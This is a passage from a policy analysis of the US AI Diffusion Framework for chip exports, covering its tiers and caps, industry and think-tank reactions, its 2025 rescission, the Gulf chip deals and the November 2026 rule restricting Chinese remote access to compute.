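Rhodium Group pointed out that, under the rule, a Tier 2 country could double its cap by aligning its controls with Washington's but could not move up to Tier 1. Heim made the same criticism to Frazier and colleagues, calling Tier 1 "a bit too rigid". He wanted the government to publish conditions for joining, so that countries would not be stuck where BIS had put them. Egan expected countries to move between the tiers anyway, through bilateral deals that also covered trade. Such private deals would have favoured the countries with the most to offer Washington, rather than rewarding any country that improved its enforcement, as published conditions would have done.

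As a compromise, CSIS proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. They would get larger caps and faster VEU approvals. CSIS also suggested revising the limits every year so that these countries would not fall further behind as American clusters grew.

CSIS thought few countries would openly side with China. It thought several were more likely to gradually build a "Third Way", a cheaper set of chips and software that could not match Nvidia's but would be good enough for ordinary uses. They might design specialized chips together, or use RISC-V, a free chip design standard that no company or government controls. CSIS admitted RISC-V was not ready for this, and expected countries to keep buying American chips in the meantime.

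Egan doubted governments would pay for such independence. The United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about relying on China for critical minerals, yet had done little to find other suppliers. Advanced AI chips would be even harder to replace because making them takes rare expertise and enormous investment. Egan thought lost trust was more likely to hurt American technology companies in other markets, where customers could switch more easily.

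Malaysia's interest in Huawei suggests a cheaper form of independence than either of them described. Instead of developing its own chips, a government could buy slower ones from China for its most sensitive work and use American clouds for everything else. The rule's restrictions on Chinese suppliers would have discouraged this for any Malaysian company that wanted VEU status, but would not have applied to a company content with licensed chips.

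### Which companies objected, and why?

Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule. According to Rhodium Group, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, said it would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia sells chips to governments and local cloud companies as well as to hyperscalers, so it stood to lose sales wherever a country reached its cap. Caixin Global (2025) noted that Nvidia's share price fell more than 10% in a week.

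Before the rule came out, Oracle claimed it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and help China gain ground, Caixin reported. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the distribution of data centers, because more than three quarters of AI capacity was in Tier 1, where the rule left sales to local companies almost unrestricted. Even losing all of Tier 2 would have shrunk the market by far less than 80%. The 7% limit was a serious problem for Oracle, though, and Patel and colleagues judged that Oracle had the most to lose of any American cloud company.

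Microsoft's first response was neutral, and Heim thought the rule suited the company. But the 7% limit constrained Microsoft too, and Patel and colleagues found that its planned investments in Malaysia would bring it right up to that limit. In February Rhodium Group described the large cloud companies as broadly opposed to the rule, because it was expensive to comply with and could stop them expanding in attractive Tier 2 markets. The rule gave Microsoft an advantage over smaller competitors, but the company would have had more freedom without the rule.

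Objections continued in April, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked BIS to "rethink" a rule it considered too complicated and far-reaching, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The AI developer Anthropic, by contrast, urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), arguing that the rule was essential to competing with China and would reduce smuggling. Rhodium observed that developers of closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would benefit commercially if controls held back Chinese competitors.

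Heim told both interviewers that public protest was a poor measure of harm. Companies had always disliked export controls, but this time they had seen a leaked draft and a new president was about to take office, so they had an unusually good chance of stopping the rule. Goodrich suggested looking at what companies told their shareholders. Some had called earlier controls catastrophic in public, then told investors they expected no effect. When he spoke, no company had warned its shareholders about this rule.

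Small cloud companies had a stronger case against the framework than Nvidia or Oracle. VEU applicants had to meet 19 sets of requirements and win approval from four government departments. Patel and colleagues called the result "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, though they expected larger specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave and G42 to cope. Goodrich wondered whether a small Nepalese cloud company would get through the process, but also whether it should be building an AI data center at all. He thought a country like Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI than on owning the hardware.

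CSIS explained how the rule could have pushed data center owners toward the hyperscalers without any decision by their governments. An owner in Malaysia borrows heavily to build a data center and expects to repay the loan from rent. If its local tenants have to wait for VEU approval, the loan payments come due while the building is empty. A hyperscaler with Universal VEU status can install chips much sooner, so the owner leases to it instead.

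This would have worked only while the hyperscalers were below their own limits. In Malaysia, Oracle was over the limit and Microsoft was close to it, so some buildings could have stayed empty. CSIS expected part of the demand to move to Tier 1 countries, especially Australia, which had about 3,000 megawatts planned. Rhodium warned that other countries might bring competition cases against a policy that favoured established American companies. Both outcomes would have made Tier 2 governments less willing to accept the terms.

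### Could BIS have enforced the rule?

The rule would have made BIS responsible for tracking chips in well over a hundred countries. Egan told Frazier and colleagues that the bureau was reportedly underfunded already and was struggling to keep up with its existing work. Goodrich added that diverted chips were very hard to find because there was so little record of who held the world's AI chips. The VEU reports would have supplied much of that record, but BIS staff would have had to check them.

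The exception for small orders was one likely weak point, because a smuggler could set up many companies, hide their common owner and have each order up to 1,700 H100s a year. Patel and colleagues noted that Huawei had already used complicated networks of shell companies to buy other chips and chipmaking tools, and they expected the government to be unprepared for the same tactic here. The statements that buyers had to sign would at least have given investigators records to trace.

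Think tanks that shared the rule's aims disagreed about what to do. Like Heim, CSIS thought the VEU programme could reduce the number of licences BIS had to review. It proposed that BIS move the freed staff to enforcement and build automated systems to track chip installations and flag possible diversion early. These systems would help with companies that report honestly, but smugglers could still enter false data.

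Rhodium Group thought the main problem was that AI companies can make a major advance in three months, while officials may need longer to close a loophole. It mostly forecast changes and did not recommend any. It expected the Trump administration to simplify the tiers and ratios and negotiate with countries one by one, and thought regulators would eventually require chipmakers to track every chip they exported.

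CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) supported the framework's security aims but called for a rule that BIS could realistically enforce. It recommended keeping small orders easy everywhere and concentrating limits on countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If the government dropped the controls on model weights, CNAS wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. It also urged Washington to promote American AI abroad so that partners would see some benefit from cooperating. This plan would have given BIS less to do and offended fewer governments, but it would have kept the small-order exception that Patel and colleagues thought smugglers would exploit.

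The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, wanted to rely more on technology and on pressuring importing countries. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended technology that verifies a chip's location, so that BIS could detect smuggling without sending inspectors to every site. It also recommended strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold American controls. Under the framework, a Tier 1 country could import freely even if its enforcement was poor. The IAPS proposal would have made a country's access to chips depend on its conduct, as Heim wanted, but it could have angered the allies whose cooperation BIS needed.

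IAPS also showed how weak enforcement could help China compete abroad. It cited reports that TSMC had made enough chip dies for Huawei to produce a million Ascend 910Cs, more than half of the 1.8 million Ascends in the projection CSIS used.

A rule covering fewer countries might not have been easier to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that after Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If officials imposed controls there, smuggling could move to India or Latin America, and they would have to extend the controls again. Carnegie therefore thought officials might eventually return to dividing countries into three groups, in a simpler and stronger version of the framework.

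## Why was the rule rescinded, and what followed?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and, later, a replacement. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

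Companies and foreign governments had made the same complaints since January, and BIS offered no new evidence for them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a broader argument at an investment forum in Riyadh that day. He said the rule had "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world", Reuters reported. Sacks and the framework's defenders both wanted other countries to build on American technology, but they disagreed about whether conditions on sales would steer those countries toward American companies or drive them away.

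BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement, which the law firm Akin Gump lists in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In one, BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced Chinese chips, specifically naming Huawei's Ascend chips. That prohibition forbids dealing in goods made or shipped in breach of U.S. export rules. In another, BIS warned of the consequences of letting anyone use American chips to train or run Chinese AI models. In the third, it told companies how to protect their supply chains against diversion.

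Kharon, a trade-risk research company, thought the guidance showed a narrower policy aimed specifically at China's access. The warning about Huawei also served the aim of building a U.S.-led AI ecosystem. The framework had required only validated end users to give up Chinese chips, but BIS was now warning every company that used them.

### An announcement is not a repeal

An agency normally has to write and publish a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS took 18 months to do this. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The framework, including its worldwide licence requirement, remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026.

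Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the framework was still legally in effect because Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding it. But GAO considered the order not to enforce the framework a rule in itself, because the order was final, applied to everyone, and removed licensing and reporting duties much as a repeal would. In GAO's view, Commerce should therefore have submitted the order to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it.

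This distinction mattered to exporters because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, which is longer than a presidential term. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their sales against the framework, although it thought they could argue that they had relied on the BIS announcement.

### Deals with the Gulf states

The administration began negotiating with countries one at a time. It announced the rescission on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to large AI projects. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an article in the online national security journal Just Security, cites reports that the Emirates could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies operating there the rest. A planned campus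 in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. Saudi Arabia would start with 18,000 chips.

Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the Emirates' one-year supply would be ten times the framework's basic three-year country cap. The framework's 7% limit would also have been an obstacle, because American companies would have needed about 5.7 million H100s worldwide to place 400,000 in the Emirates.

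The deals, like the framework, favoured American operators in how they divided the chips. Supporters said the deals tied Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American technology, while critics objected to putting so much infrastructure in authoritarian countries whose interests only partly matched those of the United States. Just Security could not establish what security conditions applied, who could use the data centers remotely, or what penalties Washington could impose. Heim had thought the long negotiations over Microsoft and G42 showed officials that they needed a general policy, but the administration had now returned to negotiating case by case.

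Chip exports to the Gulf still needed licences after the rescission, because BIS had required them since 2023. In Just Security's view, this older requirement had given Washington its leverage in the talks, and officials might impose similar requirements elsewhere to get similar deals.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Commerce did not authorize a large chip shipment to the Gulf until November 2025. It then approved 35,000 of Nvidia's latest-generation Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. That was enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 over three years. Commerce attached security and reporting conditions and pressed the Emirates to make the investments it had promised. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch.

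War with Iran made the projects even harder. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Just Security estimated that a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs and the price of war insurance would together probably make a data center in the Emirates less profitable than one in the United States, even though the Emirates could build slightly faster before the war.

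On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for chip exports to the United Arab Emirates by moving it into Country Group A:5, which contains long-standing American allies. G42 could now buy as many chips as it could afford, without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The change also removed limits on Chinese remote access, which officials had written into the licences. Just Security found no new security commitments in return, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. Just Security also noted that Trump's family had financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm.

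In the framework's terms, the Emirates had moved from Tier 2 to something like Tier 1. Heim had wanted countries to move up by meeting published conditions, but the Emirates did so through a bilateral deal, as Egan had expected. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the same treatment, but they can learn little from the Emirates' case about what Washington would require.

The change may strengthen the Emirates' ties to American technology. But Heim's argument also depended on continued oversight of data center operators, and on American companies running most of the data centers. The U.S. government gave up much of that oversight, and G42 no longer needs an American partner to get chips.

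### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy chips freely?

In 2026, officials began to worry that the rollback had also let Chinese companies buy advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. The rollback's effect was unclear because the framework had moved an older requirement to a different part of the regulations.

Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The framework absorbed this requirement into a worldwide one for the most capable chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. On 31 May, BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not, because the non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to Chinese companies. However, BIS did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they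 already had.

Some officials thought there had been a real gap and were concerned that companies such as Alibaba could have used it to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, relayed a Reuters estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved this way, but the estimate is very uncertain because it came from one unnamed person in the supply chain. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that wants stronger controls, saw clear evidence that companies tied to China's military industry had gained access to powerful computing. It also criticized Commerce for approving sales of better chips to China itself in exchange for a share of the revenue.

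The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the stronger legal case. In January 2026 it had agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China case by case, but said it would keep presuming denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. That policy would have made little sense if the subsidiaries needed no licence. Nvidia told Reuters that Commerce had already sent it a letter stating the requirement. GAO's reasoning also implies that the framework was still law, so these sales needed a licence even if the requirement had become part of the framework.

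But exporters had also read an announcement that BIS would not enforce the framework, and BIS waited a year to clarify that announcement publicly. Some exporters may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries believing that nobody would object. BIS's account of the law and the officials' claim that chips got through could therefore both be correct.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed to another gap in the guidance. Foundries such as TSMC no longer had to do extra checks to ensure that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies. Huawei had already obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary, so this gap could matter as much as any sale of finished chips.

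### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally repealed the framework in a larger rule that it released for public inspection on 16 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), officials at Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

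The interim final rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It removed most of the framework, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide rules on chips made abroad with American technology. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

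The most important new control concerns remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, which Crowell & Moring described in January 2026. The November rule controls the chips instead of the rental service, so BIS does not need that power to enforce it. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

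"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Based on CSIS's figures for the GB300, about 200 of those newer chips would reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among them. The control also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were lawful, but Morrison Foerster considered those claims contestable. Recommendation systems in online shops and social media are exempt, so ByteDance might still be able to run part of TikTok on rented chips abroad.

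The rule also restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of what BIS called "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence, in return for monthly reports. The Commerce Department threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

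BIS also tightened the checks on foundries. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data center chip, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. This partly addresses McGuire's criticism.

### How the old and new controls differ

| | AI Diffusion Framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100 equivalents under ordinary licences through 2027; up to double for cooperative governments | None |
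| Where sellers need a licence | Worldwide, with exemptions for Tier 1 companies, VEUs and small orders | Countries covered before the framework, plus five more; worldwide for sales to Chinese companies or data centers that provide them significant compute |
| U.S. cloud companies | At least 50% of chips in the United States; at most 25% in Tier 2 and 7% in one Tier 2 country | No required shares; no licence for the five added countries if they meet reporting terms |
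| Remote access | Restrictions on training runs above 10^26 operations | Licence needed to provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s |
| Model weights | Licence needed for the largest closed models | No equivalent control |

The new rule is much stricter about China's remote access to chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the framework would have barely restricted rentals of that size. The new threshold also applies when a Chinese company rents chips to run models, a use that Heim thought was becoming more important. But an Indian or Brazilian company can now rent enough compute to train a frontier model, which the framework would have prevented.

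American cloud companies now have more freedom to build abroad. Under the framework, Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit, whoever its customers were. Oracle can now bring in as many chips as it likes for Malaysian customers, but would need a licence to provide significant compute to ByteDance, except for exempt recommendation systems. The new rule therefore deals more directly with the conflict between building infrastructure for partners and keeping compute from China. But it depends on sellers and operators knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company can use a shell company to conceal its identity when it rents chips as well as when it buys them.

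A Malaysian cloud company has lost the framework's routes for Tier 2 buyers and now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. In these five countries, the new rule gives American operators a clearer advantage than the framework did. But Polish and Swiss companies, which the framework had placed in Tier 2, can again buy chips without a licence.

### Rhodium's forecast for the compute gap

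In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group called the November rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term but was less confident about enforcement. It cited reports that Commerce had paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Commerce added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted buyers on 23 November, after the affair became public.

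Rhodium compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two policy scenarios. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through U.S. hyperscalers. The American advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027, then falls to five to one by 2030, or to three to one if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

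The second scenario assumes that Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The advantage in 2027 would then be twelve to one instead of six to one. By 2030 it would be seventeen to one if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five to one if it grows quickly. These measures would make more than a threefold difference in 2030 if production grows slowly, and less than a twofold difference if it grows quickly.

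Renting compute to China through hyperscalers would apply Heim's reasoning about dependence to a country that the framework tried to exclude. Washington could cut Chinese companies off if it controlled their supply, but it would have little leverage while they could smuggle chips or rent them from less regulated companies. Rhodium thought either policy would first require closing those routes. It expected that the most likely outcome was an inconsistent mix of the two, because the administration feared Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers kept gaining and losing influence. Beijing would continue trying to do without American chips.
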